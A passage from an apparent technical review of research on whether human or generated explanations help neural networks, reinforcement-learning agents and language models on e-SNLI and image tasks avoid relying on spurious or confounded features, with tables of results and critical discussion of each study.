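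Each percentage is an average over only three training runs, but the differences between the columns, which range from 40 to 71 points, are much larger than the variation between runs. The standard deviation between runs was at most 2.9 points with explanations and 7.6 without.

### Experiments with a magic wand

In another experiment, the agents had to find out for themselves which dimension mattered. Each episode had four trials, and the agent earned rewards for choosing the object that was unique in one dimension (colour, shape or texture), which stayed the same throughout the episode. In each of the first three trials, the agent could use a magic wand once to change the colour, shape or texture of an object next to it. In the fourth trial, the wand stopped working and a different object was unique in each dimension, as in the deconfounded test above. A correct choice earned a reward of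 1 in each of the first three trials and 10 in the fourth, which gave the agent an incentive to use the early trials to gather information.

No object was unique at the start of an early trial. At the easy levels, all the objects were alike, so the agent could change one object's colour and then choose that object. If this earned a reward, colour was the right dimension. At the hard levels, the values came in pairs. With two red and two blue objects, for example, the agent had to turn one red object blue and then choose the other red one, which was now unique.

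| Level | With explanations | Without explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 96.9% | 24.0% |
| Hard | 90.5% | 24.6% |

The explanations in this experiment also named the rewarded dimension, even after a failed trial. An agent that read them would have known the answer to the last trial. But the explanations were only targets for the agents to predict, so the agents had to infer the dimension from their own experiments. To predict which dimension the text would name, the network had to keep track of earlier results, which it also had to do for the last trial.

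An agent that experimented properly could have learned this task from the rewards alone, so the experiment doesn't test whether an explanation can resolve what rewards leave ambiguous. But without explanations, the agents' performance stayed at chance.

### What made the explanations useful

Lampinen and colleagues ran several controls to find out why the explanations helped, all on the ordinary odd-one-out tasks or the wand task. They reported none for the confounded rooms.

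The researchers first tested whether the explanations had to be relevant. When explanations were drawn at random from all those possible in any room, the agents did no better than without explanations, so having structured text to predict was not enough. The researchers also tried explanations that were possible in the agent's current room but unrelated to what it was doing, presenting them on about 10% of steps. With these, agents in the ordinary 2D task learned much more slowly than with normal explanations but eventually did about as well. In the wand task, they didn't learn at all.

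Whether property or reward explanations helped more depended on the task. In the ordinary 2D task, either kind was enough, although agents learned faster with both. In 3D, property explanations helped more, perhaps because they taught the agent what to remember about an object it would soon lose sight of. At the hard levels of the wand task, agents learned nothing from property explanations alone. They made some progress with reward explanations alone, which linked an experiment to its result, but needed both kinds to learn the task completely in the time available.

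Reconstructing the image provides far more information than a sentence does, but it could not replace the explanations. Agents with explanations learned the 2D task even when Lampinen and colleagues removed the head that reconstructs the image, while agents with that head but no explanations did not. The 2D agents normally had this head, so having to reproduce every object's shape and texture evidently did not stop the agents without explanations from preferring colour in the confounded experiment.

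Teaching the properties by other means didn't help either. In another control, agents spent half their episodes choosing the object that matched a word such as "red". They learned the odd-one-out task no faster than agents without this training.

Lampinen and colleagues also let the agents read the explanations. Reading them did not help in the 2D task, and it made learning worse when the agents also had to predict them. They suggest that an agent can easily ignore an input, and that when the text is both input and target, the agent can copy it without learning anything about the task. But the comparison puts inputs at a disadvantage, because a reward explanation arrives after the choice it explains. Lampinen and colleagues did not test showing the agent each explanation just after it had made its prediction.

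### Why the agents succeeded where the counting model failed

The most visible difference from the counting task is that RoBERTa-base received explanations as inputs, while the agents learned to predict them. Lampinen and colleagues compared these two uses in their agents, but only in rooms where the rewards distinguished the dimensions. The comparison shows that predicting explanations helps an agent learn a hard task, but leaves open whether reading them could also steer an agent in the confounded rooms.

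Training a model to predict explanations may not always work better than giving it explanations as input. Predicting human explanations had not made text classifiers more accurate, while explanations in the prompt often did steer GPT-3. When Si and colleagues named features other than the one a dataset was designed for, the instruction-trained version's accuracy on those features rose by an average of 33.8 points, from 30.5%. GPT-3 already knew English, whereas the agents had to learn what the words meant during the same training.

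The agents may also have been able to learn this because feature values recombined from one episode to the next. Lampinen and colleagues point out in a footnote that this happened even though uniqueness was always confounded in training. For example, the correct object might be a green striped triangle in one room and a green checkered square in another. A network that predicted the word "triangle" from the colour green would be wrong in the second room, and L_text would push it towards using shape. The text therefore gave the network evidence for telling the features apart, which the rewards did not.

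Even so, the network could have used shape to predict the words and colour to choose the object without losing any reward. Lampinen and colleagues think that predicting explanations made the named feature easier for the action head to use. This fits their results in the ordinary 2D task, where the text loss fell substantially before the agents mastered the task. They report no such measurements for the confounded rooms, but if the same pattern held there, information about shape would have been readily available while the action head was still learning which feature to use.

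On this account, the two candidate reasons depend on each other. Recombination can teach an agent what "triangle" means only if the agent is penalised for predicting the wrong word. RoBERTa-base also saw many combinations of integers, but its loss depended only on the labels, which could not separate the two pairs in the confounded data. The penalty would not be enough without recombination either. If all the triangles in the agents' training, and only the triangles, had been green, the agents could have predicted "triangle" from colour.

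Lampinen and colleagues never varied whether values recombine or always occur together, so their experiments can't separate the effect of recombination from the effect of using explanations as inputs rather than targets. Separating the two would require training agents in the confounded rooms under all four combinations of these conditions.

The two studies also differ in how the learner had to use the explanations. Each group of agents received explanations of a single dimension throughout training, so at test it needed only a fixed preference for, say, shape. In the counting task, the causal pair changed with the indicator, so the model had to use the explanation again for each sequence. The wand task also required agents to change dimensions between episodes, but they could tell from the rewards which one to use.

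The explanations also differed in what a model must learn to predict them. To predict that an object is uniquely striped, a network has to compare its texture with that of the others, and the same comparison identifies the object to choose. In the counting task, a model could learn to predict the full explanation by memorising one list for each index, without counting anything. Training a model to predict those lists would therefore probably not be enough to reproduce the agents' success.

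*Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) used a language model's feedback, delivered through the reward, to try to correct agents that had learned to go to a location instead of a goal. The feedback failed when the goal appeared only within a small region during training, because the agents had no separate source of evidence to distinguish the goal from its position.

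### Learning from an expert's actions

In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) replaced reinforcement learning with imitation. Agents learned to copy the recorded actions of a hand-written expert program while again predicting explanations. After training in the confounded rooms, these agents also tended to choose the object that was unique along the dimension they had learned to explain. The effect therefore does not depend on agents earning rewards or trying out their own actions. The result also refines the earlier finding about relevance, because these explanations described the expert's behaviour and still worked.

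The same paper tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters and no training beyond predicting text, on a written version of the wand task. Its prompt contained four complete example episodes, in which only two of the three dimensions ever earned a reward. Each trial in the examples ended with an explanation, such as "The rewarding dimension must not be color", and the final choice came with a line of reasoning. The model then had to experiment in a new episode, where the third dimension earned the reward, and write its own explanations and reasoning.

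Chinchilla succeeded on the third dimension only when the examples contained explanations, reasoning or both, and most reliably with both. It also stayed far above guessing when the final trial contained an unexpected fourth object. But the result depended on the examples. The researchers chose the best of ten candidate prompts for each condition, using episodes with the two familiar dimensions. When the expert in the examples stopped experimenting as soon as it found the right dimension, the model did drastically worse with texture as the third dimension, because the examples never showed the expert trying texture or failing more than once.

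Here explanations worked as inputs to a model that already understood the words. But Chinchilla learned from them how to investigate, and it used the results of its experiments to work out which dimension mattered. The test therefore provides no evidence about confounded features. The rule was also simple, since only one dimension mattered at a time. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes earlier work in which language-model agents had to find out which objects activate a machine. They reliably learned rules where any one of several objects was enough, but failed when a combination was required.

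### Text written by a program

A program with perfect knowledge of the room generated all the agents' explanations from templates. Each feature value had its own word, and the agents saw similar sentences over and over. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that people can learn from a single explanation because they already know the language, while their agents could not. They add that a program usually won't have the right explanation outside such environments, so people may have to write it. The confounded experiment used only the 2D rooms, with three feature dimensions to choose from.

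Later work suggests that the choice of text matters a great deal even in worlds this simple. In *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning*, Nasir, James and colleagues (2026) trained agents on 60 grid-world tasks, with ten runs per task. An extra head predicted a templated description of the agent's position, its goal and subgoal, whether its last action had brought it closer, and what it was carrying. On tasks where the agent had to create an object and then reach or hold it, agents with this head always did better than identical agents without it. On the hardest tasks, both did badly.

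When Nasir and colleagues removed parts of the text on a few tasks, predicting only the goal and subgoal helped little, but predicting the position and the effect of the last action worked well. The goal doesn't change within a task, so a network can memorize that line without representing anything about its current situation. Their tasks did not include confounded features, so the experiment shows which texts helped agents learn, but not which would get them to use one feature rather than another that fits equally well.

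Explanations by human annotators lack the regularity that made these texts easy to learn. Two people may give the same reason in different words, or different reasons for the same label. An agent that needs many repetitions to connect "triangle" with a shape would have a much harder time learning from human explanations.

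## Human explanations on language benchmarks

The earlier experiments used integer lists and room descriptions generated by programs, but most tests of explanations written by people use natural language inference, the two-sentence task from the first section. The first sentence is the premise and the second is the hypothesis. The label is "entailment", "contradiction" or, if the premise leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, "neutral". In one problem, the premise describes a baby who decides to play with a guitar, and the hypothesis is "A blonde baby". The label is "neutral", and the explanation is "Not all babies are blonde."

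In e-SNLI, annotators wrote about 549,000 explanations for problems from an earlier dataset, SNLI. They also marked words in the sentences, and other researchers have used these marks to supervise a model's attention.

SNLI contains many spurious cues. Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022), in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, counted 3,496 features, nearly all of them single words, that had a statistically significant correlation with a label. "Sleeping" is correlated with contradiction, presumably because an easy way to contradict a description of busy people is to say they are asleep. If the premise is "A dog is napping on the porch" and the hypothesis is "An animal is sleeping", the label is entailment, but a model that relies on the word "sleeping" answers "contradiction". Such cues can raise accuracy on SNLI substantially. Kavumba, Brassard and colleagues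 (2023), in *Prompting for explanations improves Adversarial NLI. Is this true?*, found that a model trained on labels alone reached 63.7% accuracy when given only the hypothesis, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

Explanations can therefore change both a model's ordinary accuracy and its reliance on spurious features. Ordinary accuracy is measured on test problems from the same source as the training data. These problems contain the same cues, so a model that relies on "sleeping" loses little accuracy. Reliance on spurious features shows up only on problems where the cue points to the wrong label. HANS, the challenge set from the first section, includes such problems. In one, the premise "if the psychologists ran, the programmers existed" contains every word of the hypothesis "the psychologists ran" but does not entail it.

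The main fine-tuning studies date from 2021 to 2023, and the largest model in them is GPT-3. They are evidence about how explanations worked in models that are now several generations old.

### Ordinary accuracy

Hase and Bansal tested the retrieval method from their counting task on three human-written datasets, again with RoBERTa-base. Besides e-SNLI, they used SemEval and TACRED, where the task is to name the relation between two marked items in a sentence. For "SUBJ's husband OBJ died in 1995", the label is "spouse", and the explanation is that "s husband" occurs between the two items, with at most five words between them. SemEval had only 203 such explanations, and TACRED had 169.

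| Dataset | Training examples | Without explanations | With retrieved explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 5,000 | 84.83% | 85.04% |
| e-SNLI | 10,000 | 85.52% | 86.03% |
| e-SNLI | 50,000 | 87.90% | 87.55% |
| e-SNLI | 549,367 | 91.06% | 91.41% |
| SemEval | 5,000 | 75.21% | 75.73% |
| SemEval | 7,016 | 76.94% | 76.91% |
| TACRED | 5,000 | 84.24% | 84.51% |
| TACRED | 10,000 | 85.51% | 86.14% |
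| TACRED | 68,124 | 88.29% | 88.59% |

None of the nine differences is statistically significant. On the full e-SNLI data, explanations added 0.35 points with a margin of error of 0.79, so the result is compatible with anything from a small loss to a gain of about 1.1 points. Adding labeled examples helped more. Doubling the TACRED training set from 5,000 to 10,000 examples raised accuracy by about 1.3 points without explanations.

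The method may be poorly suited to e-SNLI because it retrieves explanations of other problems, and "Not all babies are blonde" is little help with a problem about a family at dinner. Hase and Bansal also measured only ordinary accuracy on these datasets, so they would have missed any change in which features the model used that didn't affect its score.

A model can also generate a new explanation for each problem. Zhou and Tan (2021), in *Investigating the Effect of Natural Language Explanations on Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, tried this on HANS, whose problems come from 118 sentence templates, and wrote an explanation template for each. If the premise is "the psychologist by the programmers saw the essayist" and the hypothesis is "the psychologist saw the essayist", the explanation is "the psychologist by the programmers is still the psychologist". One BERT model learned to generate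 these explanations, and a second predicted the label from the problem and the generated explanation.

Zhou and Tan trained models on four fifths of the templates at a time, with between 1 and 16 problems per template, and tested them on familiar and new templates with familiar and new words. In every combination, the system with explanations did worse than a classifier trained only on labels. Training on e-SNLI first helped with new words and templates, but explanations still lowered accuracy.

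The generated explanations scored high on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with a reference text. With 16 problems per template, they scored above 90 on familiar words and templates. But when a problem contained new words, 99% of the plain BERT model's explanations mentioned people or places that were not in the problem. For a problem about chaplains, a singer and an author, the model wrote about psychologists, a musician and strategists.

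When Zhou and Tan supplied the correct explanations at test time, accuracy rose sharply. This was at least partly due to label leakage, because the phrase "we do not know" appeared only in explanations of problems without entailment. The classifier therefore relied on explanations that helped only when they were correct, and the generated ones often omitted the phrase where it belonged, especially with new words and templates.

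Zhou and Tan tested whether explanations help a model learn more from a few HANS examples, and found that they did not help BERT. The HANS templates include problems with complete word overlap under both labels, so the training labels are already evidence against the rule that overlap means entailment. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether explanations can make up for confounded data.

### Cues that occur naturally

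Ross and colleagues looked directly at reliance on spurious features, using self-rationalisation, which means training a model to produce an explanation together with its answer. Their models wrote the label before the explanation. They fine-tuned six models from the T5, BART and GPT-2 families, with 140 to 774 million parameters, on between 1,000 and 100,000 SNLI problems. Each result for natural-language inference is an average over five training runs.

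They split part of the SNLI test set into an easy subset, where the 3,496 cues point to the right label, and a hard subset, where they point to a wrong one. The gap in accuracy between the two indicates how much a model relies on the cues. They also used three other test sets: HANS, problems that people had edited to change the label, and the SNLI problems that an earlier model got wrong when it saw only the hypothesis. The table shows the results for BART-large with 1,000 training problems.

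| Test | Without explanations | Change with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI test | 84.62% | +1.05 |
| Edited problems | 71.20% | +1.75 |
| HANS | 50.18% | +0.44 |
| Hypothesis-only failures | 73.68% | +1.56 |
| Hard subset | 73.82% | +2.04 |
| Gap between easy and hard subsets | 14.70 points | −2.04 |

Explanations helped slightly on every test here. The change in the gap is about as large as its standard error, partly because the easy subset contains only 76 problems. With small training sets, explanations generally made the BART and GPT-2 models less reliant on cues. With larger training sets, they made BART-base and both GPT-2 models, but not BART-large, worse on the hard subset and on the hypothesis-only failures, and widened the gap. Within each family, the larger model generally gained more or lost less.

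The results were less consistent on a second task, multiple-choice commonsense questions. The larger BART and GPT-2 models generally improved, but the smaller ones and both T5 models tended to rely more on cues when trained on all 7,598 questions. Most gains on the hard subset were no larger than the noise. Ross and colleagues found only 43 cues in this dataset, so there may have been little reliance on cues for explanations to correct.

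Kavumba and colleagues got much larger effects. Their models also gave the label before the explanation, in the form "No it is neutral because ...". They fine-tuned models with 60 million to 11 billion parameters on a third of the training data from e-SNLI and from ANLI, a dataset of human-written problems that existing models got wrong. T5 with 3 billion parameters improved on nearly everything.

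| Test | Labels only | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI, ordinary test | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| SNLI hypothesis-only failures | 84.0% | 89.7% |
| ANLI, third and last round | 57.9% | 74.8% |
| Edited problems | 79.3% | 88.3% |
| HANS, word overlap | 94.2% | 94.2% |
| HANS, subsequence | 46.3% | 30.3% |
| HANS, constituent | 38.6% | 17.1% |

In HANS's subsequence problems, the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise, and in its constituent problems, the hypothesis is a complete grammatical part of the premise. Explanations made T5 considerably worse at both. Ross and colleagues also found that explanations hurt their T5 models on HANS, whatever the size of the training set. But in Kavumba and colleagues' experiment, explanations raised BART-large's score from 27.3% to 63.7% on the subsequence problems and from 22.4% to 63.8% on the constituent problems. So the same explanations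 can make one pretrained model rely more on a cue and another rely on it less. Ross and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from how the models were pretrained, but nobody has tested this.

The gain on ANLI is so large that it needs replication. A 60-million-parameter T5 trained with explanations scored 59.1% on the third round, more than the 3-billion-parameter version trained on labels alone. Part of the general improvement may come from the wording of the output. In an ablation without any explanations, putting "yes" or "no" before the label raised e-SNLI accuracy from 87.2% to 88.4%.

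Kavumba and colleagues propose that explanations work by weakening the link between single words and labels. They measured this link with positive pointwise mutual information,

PPMI(w, l) = max(log [p(w, l) / (p(w) p(l))], 0),

where p(w, l) is the probability that input word w and output l occur together. The value is zero if they occur together no more often than chance would predict. For "frowning" and "contradiction", it fell from 0.1 to about 0 when the outputs included explanations.

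But this statistic measures the training set, not a model's behaviour. Adding an explanation to an output doesn't change which label goes with which input. If nine in ten problems with "frowning" were contradictions before, nine in ten still are, and a model could still learn to answer "contradiction" whenever it saw the word. The statistic presumably fell because each output now contains many words besides the label, which spreads the counts over many more pairs.

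A better piece of evidence is that, with explanations, accuracy from the hypothesis alone fell from 63.7% to 33.1%, which is no better than guessing. This suggests that the model did not learn the cues in the hypothesis. However, many e-SNLI explanations compare the two sentences, and a model that has to write such comparisons may fail simply because one of the sentences is missing.

### A cue planted in the training data

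Natural cues are numerous and imperfect, so it is hard to tell which ones a model uses. Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*, therefore planted one cue at a time and made the training data completely confounded. They used four tasks with human explanations:

- e-SNLI, reduced to whether the premise entails the hypothesis
- CREAK, true and false claims about the world
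- ComVE, which of two sentences makes more sense
- SBIC, whether a social media post is offensive

One of their experiments on e-SNLI used a plural first noun as the cue. The researchers detected it with a program that labels parts of speech and did not edit any text. From the original training data, they picked 500 entailment problems whose first noun was plural and 500 non-entailment problems whose first noun was not. For example, "Children smiling and waving at camera" could be the premise of an entailment problem in this set, but not of a non-entailment problem. The rule "answer true if the first noun is plural" is therefore always right on these 1,000 problems.

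They then fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 model, Davinci, in two ways. In standard fine-tuning, it learned to output only the answer. In the other, it learned to write the human explanation, such as "The children must be present to see them smiling and waving", before the answer, and at test time it wrote its own explanation. For comparison, the researchers also fine-tuned Davinci in both ways on 1,000 ordinary problems. They tested all four models on 500 ordinary problems, in which plural nouns have almost nothing to do with the label.

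| | Standard fine-tuning | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after ordinary training | 91.6% | 89.2% |
| Accuracy after training with the planted cue | 69.0% | 85.4% |
| Change | −22.6 | −3.8 |
| Correlation between answers and cue | 0.578 | 0.221 |

The planted cue reduced the number of correct answers on 500 test problems by 113 for the standard model and by 19 for the model with explanations. The correlation between the cue and a model's answers is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when the answers always follow the cue.

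These two measures also give a rough idea of what a fully deconfounded test would show. Let a be the accuracy on problems where the cue points to the right answer, and d the accuracy where it points to the wrong one. If the cue, the labels and the model's answers are each evenly split, and the cue is unrelated to the labels, then

accuracy = (a + d) / 2 and correlation = a − d.

This gives a ≈ 98% and d ≈ 40% for the standard model, and a ≈ 96% and d ≈ 74% for the model with explanations. Ludan and colleagues did not report these figures, and the splits will not have been exactly even. But both models were right about 90% of the time after ordinary training, so the figures indicate that explanations removed most, but not all, of the reliance on the cue.

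The benefit varied considerably between tasks. The table shows Davinci's accuracy with no planted cue and its average accuracy over four planted cues: plural nouns, present tense, sentence length, and membership of a cluster of similar inputs that a person would find hard to notice.

| Task | No cue, standard | No cue, explanations | Planted cue, standard | Planted cue, explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
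| e-SNLI | 91.6% | 89.2% | 71.4% | 84.4% |
| CREAK | 84.2% | 85.0% | 69.1% | 79.1% |
| SBIC | 79.0% | 75.0% | 67.9% | 70.4% |
| ComVE | 97.0% | 95.6% | 91.9% | 91.7% |

Explanations lowered ordinary accuracy on three of the four tasks. They helped most where the standard model had relied on the planted cues. On ComVE, the standard model mostly did not rely on them, so explanations could not help much.

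The method did not work well for every cue. In another test, every offensive post in the training data mentioned a username, and no inoffensive post did. Explanations reduced the correlation between the model's answers and this cue only from 0.991 to 0.915, and accuracy dropped from 42.6% to 38.3%. Yet Ludan and colleagues introduce their method with an illustration in which explanations help GPT-3 ignore this cue. They suggest that the cue is unusually easy to pick up because the model only has to detect an "@". By contrast, when the planted cue in e-SNLI was a word such as "woman" or "girl", explanations raised accuracy from 55.8% to 86.6%.

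The results also vary from run to run. For the cluster cue on e-SNLI, the main experiment gives 70.6% accuracy without explanations and 89.2% with them, while a later analysis gives 61.4% and 79.8% for what should be the same condition. Explanations raise accuracy by almost the same amount in both, but the later accuracies are about nine points lower.

### Why the explanation could block the cue

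The e-SNLI explanations are about things like children, cameras and what must be true if someone is waving, and contain no instruction to ignore plural nouns. They may help anyway because the model writes the explanation before the answer. The planted cue predicts the answer perfectly but is almost no help in predicting the words of the explanation, so the model has to use the meaning of the sentences to write it. The answer then usually follows from the explanation, because most e-SNLI explanations give away the label. This leakage doesn't make the test unfair, since the model receives no human explanation at test time, and it may even be why the method works.

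This account would also explain why small models gained less. Their explanations are worse, and an answer based on a bad explanation is often wrong. With no planted cue, explanations lowered the score of the smallest GPT-3 model (2.7 billion parameters) by an average of 13.2 points, and Davinci's by 1.75. With planted cues, explanations raised the smallest model's score by 1.78 points and Davinci's by 6.85. The 13-billion-parameter model got 95% of Davinci's gain.

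For still smaller models, the fall in accuracy is a misleading measure. When Ludan and colleagues planted cues in the e-SNLI training data, BART-base lost 30.6 points with standard training and only 2.1 points when it also learned to write explanations. But with explanations it had scored 46.2% before they planted cues, which is worse than guessing between two answers, so it had not learned the task and had little accuracy to lose. With planted cues, BART-base scored 55.0% after standard training and 44.1% after training with explanations.

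People don't have to write all the explanations. Ludan and colleagues gave GPT-3 ten human examples and had it explain the remaining training problems, given their labels. On e-SNLI, these explanations raised accuracy with planted cues by an average of 10.1 points, compared with 13.1 for human explanations. On CREAK, the gains were 8.3 points with GPT-3's explanations and 10.0 with human ones. GPT-3 could therefore already produce much of what the explanations contributed. Fine-tuning on explanations may mainly have kept the model using abilities from pretraining instead of relying on the cue.

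### Explanations in the prompt

Ludan and colleagues also tested explanations in prompts. To GPT-3 models that had learned a planted cue through standard fine-tuning on e-SNLI, they gave prompts with ten added examples in which the cue did not predict the label. Average accuracy rose from 71.4% to 79.8% when the examples had only labels, but to just 74.4% when they also had explanations. Adding explanations reduced the gain, perhaps because the models had been fine-tuned to output only an answer.

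Later work is more favourable. *Explanations explained* (Zaninello, Dessì and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 finding by He and colleagues that adding explanations to the examples in a prompt makes models more robust. Zaninello and colleagues investigated what makes an explanation effective. They gave the model an explanation of the problem it had to solve, as a hint, instead of attaching explanations to worked examples. They tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma and DeepSeek families, on 800 problems from each of four datasets.

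On e-SNLI, the three models averaged 50% without a hint and 61% with the human explanations. Llama's explanations raised the average to 64%, Gemma's to 83% and DeepSeek's to 95%. The human explanations also helped less than the best model-written ones on the other three datasets, which tested multi-step reasoning, cause and effect, and inference in Italian. Zaninello and colleagues conclude that good explanations supply relevant knowledge that is missing from the problem.

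However, the models that wrote the explanations had been given the correct label. Zaninello and colleagues altered the texts so that they would not simply suggest the answer, but some leakage seems likely. DeepSeek scored only 34% on e-SNLI without a hint, about chance for three labels. If it could not solve the problems itself, much of the value of its explanations probably came from the label. The experiment also measured only ordinary accuracy, so it shows that models can use a helpful text about the problem they are solving, but not whether explanations make them rely less on spurious features.

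### Why the results disagree

The studies differ in several ways at once, and each varied only some of them.

| Study | Training data | Model size | Explanation content | Type of cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hase and Bansal | varied | fixed | fixed | not tested |
| Zhou and Tan | varied | fixed | fixed | new words and templates |
| Ross and colleagues | varied | varied | varied | natural cues, several tests |
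| Ludan and colleagues | varied | varied | varied | varied, including strength |
| Kavumba and colleagues | fixed in the main tests | varied | varied | natural cues, several tests |

The studies disagree most sharply on whether explanations still help when there is more training data. Ross and colleagues found that explanations helped with small training sets and often hurt with large ones. But for the cluster cue on e-SNLI, Ludan and colleagues found that the advantage of explanations grew from 18.4 to 28.8 points when they increased the training set from 1,000 to 4,000 problems.

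The strength of the correlation probably accounts for much of this. In SNLI, "sleeping" sometimes appears in entailment problems, and a larger sample contains more of these counterexamples. The model can then learn from the labels alone not to rely on the word, so explanations add less. In Ludan and colleagues' data, the cue always predicts the label, so more examples only strengthen the model's reliance on it. They also tested weaker correlations, again with the cluster cue. The table shows how many points of accuracy the explanations added or subtracted.

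| Correlation of cue and label | Effect of explanations, 1,000 problems | Effect of explanations, 4,000 problems |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −4.6 | −4.6 |
| 0.6 | −3.0 | −0.2 |
| 0.8 | +2.8 | +1.4 |
| 0.9 | +5.8 | +7.8 |
| 1.0 | +18.4 | +28.8 |

Explanations did more harm than good at a correlation of 0.2 and helped from 0.8 upwards, as one would expect if they matter most when the labels don't distinguish between two features. The impressive results with planted cues may therefore not carry over to datasets with weaker cues. The comparison of the two training-set sizes is imperfect, because the researchers trained on the larger set for one pass instead of four, with a higher learning rate. The strength of the correlation explains why the benefit might vanish in Ross and colleagues' experiments, but not why explanations made some models more reliant on cues. Learning to write explanations may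 have competed with learning the task, as Ludan and colleagues suggest for small models.

In studies that compared models of the same family, larger ones usually benefited more from explanations. But differences between families can matter more than size. T5 with 3 billion parameters got worse on parts of HANS, while the much smaller BART-large improved.

The content of an explanation also matters, and a more complete one isn't necessarily better. Ross and colleagues compared three kinds of human explanation for the commonsense questions. For a question about where to get a dog, a positive explanation says why "pet store" is right, a negative one says why "park", "rug" and the other options are wrong, and a combined one does both. With 1,000 training questions, positive explanations raised BART-large's ordinary accuracy by 2.2 points, while negative ones lowered it by 4.1 and combined ones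 by 2.3. The three kinds ranked in the same order on the hard subset.

The negative and combined explanations were about twice as long as the positive ones, but cutting them to the same maximum length did not restore ordinary accuracy. Ross and colleagues suggest that accuracy depends on how closely the text relates to the right answer. Knowing why the other options are wrong is useful to a person, but the model has to learn to predict several sentences about rugs and parks after the answer "pet store", which may teach it little about why that answer is right. Three of the studies also used irrelevant text as a control, to separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of having to write one at all.

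Hase and Bansal's classifier took explanations as input but did not generate them. None of the four studies that trained models to generate explanations varied whether the explanation came before or after the label. Ross and colleagues put it after, because earlier work had found that this gave better accuracy, and Kavumba and colleagues did the same. In both studies, explanations could influence the answer only through training. In Ludan and colleagues' experiments and in Zhou and Tan's, the generated explanation was also available as input when the model predicted the label. This may help when the explanations are good and hurt when they are bad, which would fit both the success with Davinci and the failure with BERT. Training the same models in both orders on the planted cues would show how much of the benefit comes from learning to generate explanations and how much from having one as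 input.

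## Explanations turned into constraints on training

People can write a program that converts each explanation into a change to the loss, the weights of the training examples or the data, so that the model doesn't have to interpret free text. Hase and Bansal classify these methods as priors, along with methods that use explanations to label new examples automatically.

### Penalising sensitivity to a feature

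The conversion is simplest when someone can point to the feature the model should ignore. Let mᵢ be 1 if a person has marked the input feature xᵢ as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, and let s be the model's score for label 1. The loss becomes

L = L_label + λ Σᵢ mᵢ (∂s/∂xᵢ)².

The derivative measures how much the score would change if xᵢ changed slightly, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

A toy version of the review task shows that this can work even on confounded data. Let x₁ stand for sentiment and x₂ for punctuation, each either +1 or −1, and let the score be s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. In training, x₁ always equals x₂, so s = (w₁ + w₂)x₁ and the labels constrain only the sum of the weights. Weights of 3 and 0 fit as well as 0 and 3. But if a person marks punctuation as irrelevant, the penalty is λw₂², which is 0 for the first pair of weights and 9λ for the second, so training shifts all the weight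 to sentiment. Penalising the squares of all weights equally, as is common, would instead give each feature a weight of 1.5, so the score would be 0 whenever the features disagreed and would favour neither label.

Real inputs are harder to handle. A photograph's background has thousands of pixels, and a neural network's derivative at one image doesn't reveal how the network would respond to a very different background. The penalty described earlier for marked words is more general, because it can use any attribution, meaning any estimate of how much each part of the input contributes to the model's answer. In *Machine Learning from Explanations*, Tao and Shokri (2025) know of no one who trained models with such a penalty before Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez did in 2017. Tao and Shokri object that many attribution methods are poor guides to what a model uses, so training may improve the attribution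 without changing the model's reasons. They add that the penalty and the label loss can pull the parameters in opposite directions, and that a model that has learned to avoid a wrong reason hasn't necessarily learned the right one.

A penalty is also unsuitable for features that are necessary but insufficient, such as negation, because no value of mᵢ can specify that the model should use a word only together with the words around it.

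### Boxes around the reason

Tao and Shokri's own method uses explanations that mark the causal feature. Each is a small box around the part of an image that gives the reason for its label, with no text. They divide an image classifier into an extractor f, which turns the image into features, and a classifier that uses those features, and they insert an extra layer m between the two. Each training step has two stages. The whole network first learns from the label as usual. The extractor then processes the image again with everything outside the box removed, and training adjusts the extra layer alone to reduce

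L_feat = KL(softmax(f(x′)) ‖ softmax(m(f(x)))),

where x′ is the masked image and KL measures how far one distribution is from another. The extra layer thus learns to pass on the features that the box would have produced by itself. Because the second stage leaves the extractor alone, the two losses don't compete over its parameters.

The researchers tested this on drawings of foxes and cats, which differ in the shape of their heads, on triangles pointing up or down, and on photographs of two bird species that differ only in the size of their beaks. They then added small squares to the training images as a spurious feature. Foxes had a square in the top left corner and cats had one in the top right. In the bird photographs, the colour of the square indicated the species. The test images had no squares. Each cell in the table gives the accuracy after training without squares, followed by the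 accuracy after training with them.

| Training set | Labels only | Gradient penalty of 2017 | Two-stage method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 foxes and cats | 75.4%, 61.1% | 78.5%, 56.1% | 87.4%, 69.8% |
| 1,000 foxes and cats | 83.7%, 60.1% | 81.5%, 60.5% | 90.3%, 72.8% |
| 100 triangles | 68.7%, 60.6% | 64.3%, 57.5% | 87.4%, 78.4% |
| 60 birds | 68.4%, 69.8% | 74.9%, 73.3% | 86.0%, 87.8% |

The two-stage method is the most accurate throughout, and Tao and Shokri conclude that it makes models more robust to spurious features. The evidence for that is weaker than the accuracies suggest. With 1,000 drawings of foxes and cats, the squares lowered accuracy by 23.6 points for the labels-only models and 17.5 for the two-stage models, so the boxes gave some protection. But with 500 drawings the two-stage models lost more (17.6 points against 14.3), and they also lost slightly more on the triangles.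 On the birds, the squares made little difference to any method. Most of the two-stage method's advantage was there before the squares were added, which suggests that the boxes mainly helped the models learn the task from few examples.

The test is also easier than a deconfounded one, because it removes the squares instead of putting the fox's square on a cat. A model that uses both the head and the square loses some evidence on these images, but nothing in them suggests the wrong answer. Tao and Shokri acknowledge that their method can't make a model use only the right reasons.

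Boxes cost money as well. The paper quotes 1.2 cents for labelling an image and 3.6 cents for drawing a box, so an image with both costs as much as four with labels only. The models did about as well with 50 explained drawings of foxes and cats as with 500 labelled ones, at $2.40 instead of $6.00. They did slightly better with 300 explained drawings than with 1,000 labelled ones, but at those prices the explained set would cost $14.40 and the labelled set $12.00.

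### Marks taken from the words of a sentence

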